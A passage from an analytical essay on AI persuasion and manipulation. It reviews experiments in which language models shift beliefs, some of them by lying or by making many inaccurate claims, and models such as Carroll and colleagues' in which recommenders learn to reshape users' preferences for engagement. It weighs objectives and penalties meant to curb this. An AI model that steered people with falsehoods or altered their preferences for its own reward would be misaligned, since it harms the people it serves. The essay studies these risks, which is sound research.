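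For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated how strongly they believed the summary. The model, which had their reasons and rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model instead. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

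In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. When the researchers contacted participants from the experiment with the larger effect again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant rebound in belief.

The published figures needed correcting. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science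 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. So the effect is probably real, though the exact numbers of points warrant some caution.

The study selected people who believed conspiracy theories, and a speaker with better information can expect to move such people in one direction. If we ignored this and compared people only with their starting state, a change of this size would look alarming. The change was also less complete than one might infer from the averages. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who argued with the model fell below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards their theory. The psychologist Robbie Sutton, in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, doubts that the conversations addressed the psychological needs that had drawn people to the theories.

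Later experiments tested what caused the effect. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about recent events (the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk). A chatbot reduced their confidence by about seven points compared with a control conversation about cats and dogs. It was roughly five to seven times as effective as a sheet of 15 facts with citations.

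That gap has at least two possible explanations. The chatbot could respond to the particular reasons each person gave, so it may have offered more relevant information than the sheet. Or people may respond to an attentive conversation partner in ways that have little to do with evidence. Where there was little evidence about the event, the chatbot mostly warned against jumping to conclusions and encouraged people to question their own evidence. That seems like good advice, but we can't tell from the number of points which explanation is right.

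Stronger evidence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model, which was allowed to lie, changed average belief substantially in both directions, and arguing against the theory was not consistently more effective. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and came away trusting AI more than those who heard the case against. However, conversations against the theory produced more of the very large changes in belief.

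A researcher who saw only the average shifts would have trouble telling which group the model had misled. Checking for drift would not settle the question. If the two shifts were the same size, they would cancel out across the experiment, and a participant who didn't know the model had an assigned side could not have predicted which way she would move. A participant who did know should have expected no movement on average, because the researchers had chosen the side and their choice was no evidence about the theory.

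Restricting the model to accurate information, however, greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories, which suggests that much of its persuasiveness had come from false claims.

### Political persuasion and the number of claims

Political opinions are a harder case because a rating of agreement with a policy reflects both factual beliefs and values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They gave each model a position to argue for and varied the models' size, training and instructions.

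The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving the models personal information about participants added less than half a point on average, though Akbulut and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that findings on personalisation conflict.

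These changes of belief may not all have been learning, because the methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims using a model with web search, whose ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, the shift reached 15.9 points and nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

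The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims had no extra effect after accounting for the total number of claims. Accuracy did matter a great deal in the conspiracy experiment, probably because there are far fewer true things to say in favour of a false conspiracy theory than on either side of most policy questions.

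Nearly a year later, in the same line of research, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They matched 6,923 participants with AI systems or human persuaders, without saying which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of humans.

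The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, their claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and their advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching disappeared. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

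The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

This is some evidence that people were not updating as a good Bayesian would. Thirty-seven claims from a speaker who can produce a long list for any position are much weaker evidence than thirty-seven findings that happen to support the same conclusion. People who overreact to weak evidence would be especially susceptible to a long list of it. But the number of claims may not be what persuaded participants. Slowing and shortening the replies also made them feel less understood, and coaching led debaters to make 54 per cent more claims without significantly increasing their effect. Participants also apparently didn't know that their partner had been given a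 side to argue (the published design doesn't mention telling them), so some may have reasonably taken a list of arguments as a sign of an informed opinion.

In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants rated AI higher on facts about what donations achieve, but also on appeals to regret and on drawing them into larger commitments. Many people would accept the facts and be uneasy about the pressure, but the 21.3 pence combines the effects of both. The ratings can't reliably separate these effects, because participants who felt convinced may have rated their partner highly on everything.

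The size of the change also depends on when it is measured. In September 2026, researchers contacted participants from the political experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If a significant change were defined as five points or more, the effect of the AI conversations would qualify on the day but not at the follow-up.

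A fall this steep is a kind of drift. A Bayesian who had just moved by 12.9 points would expect to stay there on average, because she would expect later shifts in either direction to balance out, given how likely and how large each might be. Part of the fall may have an innocent explanation, such as people in the comparison group hearing the same arguments later. The more natural reading is that many participants gave the arguments more weight at the time than they did afterwards, or that they forgot them. Either could happen after a good lecture as well as after a manipulative conversation.

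## Changes of preference and whose preferences judge them

When someone changes a belief, we can ask whether the new one is closer to the truth. A heater is either safe or unsafe, and two shoppers with different priors will reach nearly the same answer if they see enough honest tests. But when the steered viewer comes to prefer football to documentaries, no evidence can show that football is better, whereas documents did support the news reader's new opinion of the minister.

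Some philosophers believe there are truths about what is worth wanting, but they disagree about what these truths are, so appealing to them is unlikely to settle an argument about a video feed. Evidence can correct preferences that rest on a factual mistake. A man who takes a supplement because he thinks it prevents colds will probably stop wanting it once he learns it doesn't. But the aspiring runner may have no false beliefs about running. He has tried it and hates it, and the coach changes how much he likes it.

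Without facts to appeal to, people usually judge a change in someone's preferences by her own preferences. She has at least two sets, one from before the change and one from after, and the change may be good by one set and bad by the other.

### How people come to want new things

People sometimes acquire preferences through an experience they couldn't have evaluated beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes their core preferences or their sense of who they are. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates epistemic transformation with durian, a fruit whose smell people compare to dead rats. You can't know from this description what it is like to eat durian, or whether you would enjoy it. Paul's main example is becoming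 a parent, which she thinks transforms people in both ways.

Standard decision theory tells people to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply each estimate by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be unable to estimate how good being a parent would be, and having the child may change the preferences she would use to judge it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational choice should rest only on the preferences someone has beforehand.

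Critics think people know more about new experiences in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several replies. One is that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. In another, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason isn't choosing based on what the experience will be like, and many people want to decide about children on that basis.

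Even if the critics are right about parenthood, earlier preferences are sometimes little more than guesses. A definition that always put them ahead of later preferences would count it as manipulation when a friend coaxes you into trying durian and you turn out to love it.

People also set out to acquire values they don't yet have, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls *aspiration*. Someone who is bored by classical music but suspects she is missing something may take a course and make herself listen. She can't yet give a music lover's reasons for listening, which is why she needs the course. According to *The Art of Decision Making*, Callard thinks people try on the values they hope to have one day and change gradually, without a single moment of decision.

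The aspiring runner fits this description fairly well. At first he prefers not to run, but he wants to become someone who likes running. But aspiration can't be enough to make a change acceptable, because cult recruits aspire too. A new member may work for months to acquire the devotion he sees in others, while the leaders tell him that his doubts only show how far he has to go.

Many preferences change as people mature, without a dramatic experience or a plan. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on how preferences change with age. Adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, older adults care more about meaningful relationships, and people tend to gain self-control during adulthood.

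Maturation is hard to separate from influence, since friends, schools and the media all shape people as they grow up. Parents deliberately shape what their children want, often against the children's wishes at the time, but hardly anyone would call all moral education manipulation. Even making a choice can change a preference. The studies that Kanwal and Tran reviewed found that people come to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when they had no firm preference beforehand.

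### Wanting only what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster described a more troubling kind of change. People form *adaptive preferences* when they stop wanting what they can't have, without deciding to stop, like the fox in Aesop's fable that can't reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. Suppose a girl wants to study medicine and her family forbids it. Ten years later she says she has never wanted anything but to run a household. She may be quite content, and asking her would reveal no unmet wish.

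Cases like hers are awkward for any view that judges a change by the person's later preferences. The more she adapts, the better her restricted life scores, so her family could improve the score by restricting her until she no longer minded. Kanwal and Tran note that feminist scholars reject the idea that preferences formed under inequality can be taken at face value.

Elster contrasted this kind of adaptation with *character planning*, in which people deliberately bring their desires into line with what they can have. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report a similar distinction by the philosopher Ben Colburn. He objects to unconscious changes because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. He accepts changes that come from learning or character planning.

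This helps with the would-be doctor, but some unplanned adaptation seems fine. A dancer whose injury ends her career may gradually stop wanting to perform and come to love teaching, without deciding to. The difference may be that somebody is keeping the would-be doctor out of medicine and could stop. Comparing what the would-be doctor wanted at eighteen with what she wants at twenty-eight wouldn't reveal that.

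### The authority of earlier preferences

Because an influencer can shape a person's later preferences, the earlier ones can seem to be the ones that should have authority. A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to support this. As *Parfit and the Russians* recounts, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he asks her to promise not to consent even if he changes his mind.

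Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) gives the rest of the story. The young man tells his wife that, if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. His ideals do fade, and when he inherits the land, he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She believes the man she made the promise to no longer exists and so cannot release her.

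It is easy to side with the wife because her husband foresaw the change, saw it as corruption and took precautions against it. The steered viewer might have done the same if someone had warned her about the feed.

But much of the case's force may come from how much the peasants stand to gain and from the wife's promise. Suppose the young man were instead a reactionary who feared that he would come to pity the peasants, and made his wife promise never to let him give the land away. His preferences would be just as early and sincere, yet far fewer people would want her to hold him to them. So perhaps we side with the young socialist mainly because we approve of his ideals. And even if his wife is right to refuse, it doesn't follow that anyone manipulated him, since he may have changed simply because he grew older and richer.

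Parfit also considered someone who most wanted to be a poet when he was young but has since lost the desire. Most people would say he has no reason to write poems now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people rarely consider past preferences, although the philosopher David Boonin argues that a person's past preferences matter even after their death.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, held that the connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that past commitments bind less as these connections weaken. On this view, if the wife's husband has become a different person, he may be unable to release her from the promise, but it is also less clear why the young man should decide what happens to the older man's land.

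However, the case of the poet is about what he has reason to do now, while a complaint of manipulation is about what somebody did to him. Suppose a rival had secretly drugged him to destroy his interest in poetry. The rival would have wronged him, although he would still have no reason to write. His past desires can therefore matter to the complaint even if they no longer guide his choices.

Another reply on behalf of later selves is that they often know more. The therapy patient now knows what it is like to meet a dog without panic. But a change can bring new preferences along with new knowledge. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends and relatives have all done it and tell you it is wonderful. They know what being a vampire is like, but they also have a vampire's preferences, and their enthusiasm may reflect only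 those preferences.

### The same scores for the viewer and the runner

A small example makes the conflict easier to see. Suppose we score a year of the steered viewer's life out of 10, first by the tastes she had at the start and then by the tastes the feed would give her:

| | Initial preferences | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes stay as they are | 6 | 6 |
| Her tastes change | 2 | 10 |

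The year her tastes change scores only 2 by her initial preferences, because it is full of clips she would have found dull. She would have rejected the change beforehand, but she welcomes it afterward.

The aspiring runner could have the same scores. By his initial tastes, a year without running is worth 6 and a year of regular runs is worth 2. By his later tastes, the year without running is still worth 6, but the year of runs is worth 10. Yet most people would say the coach did not manipulate him, while many would call the feed manipulative. Any rule that uses only these four numbers must give the same verdict on both cases, so it cannot match both judgments.

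One could object that the runner's initial score is too low. He wishes he liked running, so becoming a runner should be worth more than 2 to him from the start. If we add 5 points for this wish, the change scores 7 against 6, and both sets of preferences favour it. This is a good objection, and it distinguishes him from the viewer. But the original scores covered only tastes, and the objection adds a *meta-preference*, which is a preference about which preferences to have.

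Franklin and colleagues consider meta-preferences necessary for any account of the ethics of preference change, but warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Somebody would therefore have to decide how many points the runner's wish is worth, and whether it should count if an advertiser planted it.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

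If neither earlier nor later preferences should decide alone, perhaps both should count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people choose by a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains the idea by treating these selves as a collective. The present self decides for the others and will soon hand over that power, so it should take future selves' values into account, though it may perhaps give its own slightly more weight. It may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices helped put it in its current position.

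In the example, let w be the weight on the initial preferences, which leaves 1 − w for the later ones. If the viewer's tastes stay as they are, the average is 6 whatever the weights. If they change, it is:

2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w

This is more than 6 if w is below one half and less than 6 if w is above it. At exactly one half, the two options tie.

Pettigrew's method can also handle uncertainty about what someone will come to want. Suppose that 70 per cent of the coach's clients end up loving running and 30 per cent still hate it. The training's expected score by the runner's later preferences is then 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. The training beats staying as he is only if his initial preferences get less than about 29 per cent of the weight.

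The verdict therefore depends on the weights, which the scores don't determine. Pettigrew discusses how people should set them, but the averaging rule allows any weights. A critic of the feed could give the viewer's initial tastes a weight of 60 per cent and conclude that the change was bad for her, while the company could give them 40 per cent and conclude that it was good.

Agreeing on a rule for the weights might not help. Suppose the viewer always gives 60 per cent of the weight to her current preferences. Beforehand, the change scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so she should refuse it. Afterwards it scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8, so she should be glad of it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry about Pettigrew's theory. If people reassess their weights at every decision, they may make inconsistent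 plans even when each set of weights seems reasonable.

The average also assumes that a point means the same to each self. Halving both of the viewer's later scores, from 6 and 10 to 3 and 5, would still represent the same preferences, but the change would then win only if her initial tastes had less than a third of the weight, rather than less than half. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the question as open. The selves can't settle it by reporting how strongly they feel, because each would have a reason to exaggerate, as Carroll and colleagues point out.

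Paul raises a different objection, that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people. That seems a fair description, though it may be less of a drawback for judging manipulation. An outsider who wants to know whether a feed wronged someone has to consider how both her earlier and later selves would see it.

### A model of preferences that a system can change

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model of this conflict, in order to ask what an AI system should aim for when it can change what people want. They started from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of a system that acts step by step and collects a score, called a reward, at each step. The standard version has one fixed reward function. Their version, the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has a different reward function for each of the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state,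 written θ, covers her preferences and any beliefs or emotions that affect how she rates things. The two main parts of the model are:

T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) and R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

T is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given their present states and the system's action aₜ. R_θ is the score she would give this step if she were in cognitive state θ, which can be any state she might reach. The model can therefore represent what she would think now of something that happens to her after she has changed. The designer has to choose which cognitive state's scores the system should add up, because the model doesn't determine this, and different choices can lead to very different behaviour.

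Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently gives a step 10 points if the system does nothing and −100 if it shows him that content. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing it. If the system stopped showing him conspiracy content, he would return to his original state.

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing scores a total of 30. Showing him conspiracies scores -100 at the first step, while he still objects, and 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100, so the system does best by converting him. Over two steps, converting him would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so the system would do better to leave him alone.

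Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the person would give higher scores on average after the switch than she ever could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by switching her. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the damage to users' trust comes later.

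They compared eight objectives, using Bob and several other invented people. One is Derek, whom they adapted from Parfit's poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. The system could push him into it, and he would then dislike the life. The table shows what a system would do under each objective, starting with Bob before his conversion and Derek before he writes anything:

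| Objective | How the system scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his preferences at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | By his preferences at the end | Converts him | Pushes him |
| Initial reward | By his preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
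| Constrained real-time reward | By his preferences at that step, which must develop as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | By his present preferences, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

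Final reward is the most permissive objective in Bob's case, since even over a single step, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Initial reward protects Bob only if he is not already a conspiracy theorist when the system meets him. If he is, the system does best by keeping him one and converting him again if he recovers. Initial reward is also bad for Derek. Because he once wanted his current life, the system keeps him in it even though he now rates it at −10 per step.

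Carroll and colleagues propose their own rule, ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". First, the system's behaviour must be at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. If several options pass, the system must choose one that no other passing option beats by some preferences while matching it by the rest. In the worked example, this rule would stop the feed from changing the viewer, because the change scores 2 rather than 6 by her initial tastes. It would stop the coach for the same reason, unless we counted the runner's wish to change.

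In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and a digital trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has some energy, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Under both constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, she stays on the couch.

Carroll and colleagues gave Diana the same numbers as Bob. If it is right to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, then no general objective calculated from the numbers can get both cases right. The weak point is the claim that Diana should be nudged, since unlike the runner she has asked for nothing. Carroll and colleagues assume it only for the sake of argument. They find nudging her hard to judge and acknowledge that it may be paternalistic. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant.

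They conclude that all eight objectives either lead to undesirable influence or are impractically cautious. ParetoUD arguably has both faults. In another of their examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. The system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two.

Charlie would prefer two units to one under any of the preferences he could have, so ParetoUD recommends frightening him. His anxiety doesn't count against doing so, because the model treats it as part of his preferences and it lowers his scores for one unit and two units alike. He ends up rating his situation at −5, but he would have rated it at −1 if the system had left him alone.

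### Limits on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. They overstate this when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction always meets the first requirement but can fail the second, as in Charlie's case. Their objection still holds in Diana's case.

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should do what it estimates will most improve people's lives, within limits on how it may change those people. Two of these limits are fairly well developed. *Inner coherence* caps the total conflict, added up over every step, between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. *Reflective endorsement* caps how much the person, judging by her final preferences, would rather things had gone differently.

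The runner passes both tests easily. His dislike of running conflicted with the kind of person he wanted to be, and the coach removed that conflict. The viewer may fail the coherence test if she still thinks of herself as someone who watches documentaries. But if the feed changes her self-image too, the conflict disappears, and the change scores 10 rather than 6 by her final preferences. The two tests are therefore better at detecting partial manipulation than thorough manipulation.

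Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. These limits could flag a thorough change, but they could also flag good teaching and successful therapy, as the starting-state definition does. Kanwal and Tran describe the whole framework as a sketch, and designers would still have to set each limit.

Other recent work focuses more on the risk that systems keep people from changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personal AI assistants could lock in their users' current values and so prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. It draws on Pettigrew's idea of giving weight to anticipated future selves. But an assistant that influences its user helps determine which future selves she will have, so it could satisfy them by steering her towards selves that are easy to please.

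*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which preferences an AI system should follow when people's moral preferences change over time. If someone's answers changed because she stopped considering all the information in front of her, the system should arguably ignore the change. If they changed because she had formed a more settled view, it should follow her later answers. Her answers could change in the same way in both cases, so the system would need to know why they changed.

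## Comparing with what would have happened without the influence

One way to find out why someone changed is to ask whether she would have changed anyway. A definition of manipulation can compare her beliefs and preferences after the influence, s₁, with the *counterfactual baseline*, s₁*, the beliefs and preferences she would have had at the same moment without it. On this definition, the influencer manipulates her if s₁ differs significantly from s₁*.

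This comparison avoids several problems with using the starting state as the baseline. A video app is no longer blamed for changes that a new baby or growing up would have caused anyway. A recommender that keeps a reader in one genre no longer gets an excellent score if she would otherwise have moved on.

With the new baseline, the uninformed buyer counts as manipulated, because the buyer would have heard about the recall if the seller hadn't interfered. The steered viewer still counts as manipulated, and the measure now includes only the part of her change that the feed produced. But the definition still wrongly counts the news reader, the therapy patient and the aspiring runner as manipulated. Without the newspaper, the reader would trust the minister; without the therapist, the patient would probably still fear dogs; and without the coach, the runner would still hate running. The definition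 therefore matches ordinary judgement in two of the six test cases, up from one when the baseline was the starting state.

In the remaining case, the guilt-tripped friend's judgement is the same as it would have been, so comparing beliefs and preferences doesn't reveal the manipulation. We could also compare actions, much like the test in European consumer law of whether a trader led someone to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. That would identify the guilt trip, but it would still wrongly count robbery, overtime pay and good advice as manipulation.

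In the news reader's case, whether her newspaper manipulated her also depends, oddly, on what other newspapers printed. If three others ran the same story that morning, she would have stopped trusting the minister even without her own paper, so the difference is zero and the report would not count as manipulation. If only her paper had the story, the difference is large and the same true report would count.

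### The same choice in research on side effects

AI researchers met this choice of baseline in a problem that has nothing to do with persuasion. A robot whose task is to cross a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody mentioned vases when specifying the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied systems that lose points for disturbing their surroundings. At each step the system receives:

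reward for the task − β × d(s, s′)

Here s is the state of the world, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between them, and β is the weight given to disturbance. The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the system began. The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the system had acted as it did until its last step and then done nothing.

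Suppose a dish of sushi is moving along a restaurant conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who will eat it when it reaches the end. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so a system with the starting-state baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt. A system with either inaction baseline has no such reason, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the system had done nothing.

In a second example, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the system is rewarded for rescuing it. If the system had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a disturbance at every later step. The system does best by lifting the vase off, collecting its reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, because from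 then on doing nothing leaves the vase safe. In small simulated worlds, they found that using the starting state as the baseline led to interference with the sushi, and the inaction baseline led to offsetting. The stepwise baseline avoided both when combined with a suitable measure of distance. They don't claim to have found every bad incentive.

Offsetting would be alarming in a system that works on people. A therapy app might earn 10 points for curing a phobia and lose 1 point for each week in which the patient differs from how he would have been without the app. It would end with −42 points if the cure lasted a year, but with 9 if it brought the fear back after a week. With a stepwise baseline, it would lose the point only once, so bringing the fear back would not improve its score.

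As a definition of manipulation, though, the stepwise baseline would miss a slow shift in a viewer's tastes, because it measures only one day's change at a time. Adding up the daily differences solves this, but then a feed that pushed her one way on Monday and back on Tuesday would get a high total even though her tastes ended where they started. Delayed effects are another complication. A system that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, so Krakovna and colleagues compare how the world would develop from each of the two states if the system stayed idle. Judging an advertisement that makes someone want a car in March and buy it in October would require the same kind of forecast about a person.

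### Natural shifts and a random feed

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues applied this work to tastes. Besides initial preferences, they proposed a second kind of safe shift, *natural preference shifts*. Their ideal is a user who is "omniscient" and has full control over how her preferences develop. She could directly reach and take in every item on the platform, with no recommender choosing a small selection for her.

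No such user exists, so they used an ordinary user whose recommender picks items at random as a stand-in. They measure distance as they did with initial preferences, but replace the fixed u₀ with the preferences the user would have had at each step under the random feed. The distance is therefore how much more she values the items she picked than she would have valued them if her feed had been random.

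A random feed takes away the recommender's power to steer, but it is still far from the ideal. A user with a random feed may never come across the best documentary on the platform, which the omniscient user could seek out. Random selection also reproduces any slant in the catalogue. If nine in ten clips are celebrity gossip, about nine in ten of the clips she sees will be gossip too, and a taste for gossip that she acquires this way would count as natural.

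The researchers tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could know. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and everyone began near 130 degrees. Tastes changed according to a model adapted from economics, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy but also give some weight to what they like now. The researchers set two points of attraction, at 80 and 270 degrees. Users near these points chose less randomly, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving people there.

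Some of the recommenders were myopic, meaning that they sought engagement only at the next step. Others learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that here rewarded engagement over the whole run. Carroll and colleagues trained both kinds with and without a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. The table gives the value of what users picked, added up over a run and averaged over 1,000 runs:

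| Recommender | By preferences at the time (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without a penalty produced the most engagement. But the items it led people to choose had almost no value by their initial preferences, and negative value by the preferences they would have developed under a random feed. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight, though few companies would agree.

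The improvement is also partly built in, because the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to do well on the same three scores they then used to judge them. The items people picked under penalised reinforcement learning also suited their initial tastes (6.21) better than the tastes they had at the time (5.28) or would have developed naturally (4.57), so this recommender was to some extent still catering to their initial tastes.

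A real company couldn't observe anyone's natural preferences, so it would have to estimate them with a model trained on past clicks. Carroll and colleagues tested such a model too, and penalised reinforcement learning still ranked above the unpenalised kind on the three scores combined. But the model estimated the value of the unpenalised recommender's items, by natural preferences, at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. An auditor who relied on that estimate would have concluded that the items were mildly good by the preferences these users would have had without the recommender's influence. The estimates were least accurate for the recommender that most needed checking, and for natural preferences, the baseline that the counterfactual definition depends on.

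A simulation can't show how real people's tastes change. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the environment so that a recommender trained with reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings will be like this. They also assumed a particular rule for how people choose from a list, and they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for example through people's beliefs about the world. Their results support the claim that a penalty of this kind can restrain a recommender when it can benefit from changing people's tastes, but they don't show how often real recommenders are in that position.

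A platform could study natural shifts in real users by giving a random feed to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with everyone else. This would measure the normal feed's average effect, but a complaint of manipulation is usually about one person. If the normal feed had pushed half its users towards football and the other half equally far away from it, the two groups might have the same average interest in football, even though the normal feed had changed the interest of everyone who used it.

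### Without the system, but with what?

"Without the system" can mean several things, and the answer can depend entirely on which we choose. The steered viewer's tastes went from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), away from documentaries and towards football, and she picked an item worth 1 to her. If she would have kept her old tastes with no video platform at all, the difference is still 0.4. If a random feed would have moved her tastes to (0.8, 0.6), the item would have been worth 0.96 to her, and the difference is 0.04. If she would otherwise have joined a rival platform whose feed does the same thing, her tastes would be the same, and the difference is 0.

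Each comparison serves a reasonable purpose. The first measures how watching videos online has affected her, and the second isolates the effect of choosing items for her. The rival's feed may well be the most realistic alternative, since people who leave one video app often open another. But it is useless for assigning blame, because if two companies had equally manipulative feeds, neither feed would count as manipulative when compared with the other.

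Even after we settle on one comparison, what would have happened without the influence may be bad. A man whose friends are drawing him into gambling will come to love it if nobody intervenes. An app that kept him interested in chess would move him away from that course, so a penalty on such moves would discourage the app from helping him. The girl whose family forbade her to study medicine would "naturally" stop wanting to. A teacher who kept her ambition alive would count as the manipulator, but her family would not, because they are part of the background. Even in the 2022 simulation, users shown a random feed drifted towards the opposite point of attraction from the one the trained recommenders pushed people towards.

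Carroll and colleagues can accept much of this, since they expect some false alarms and a screening test can be useful despite them. But under a definition based on natural shifts, the chess app counts as having manipulated the man, which is plainly wrong.

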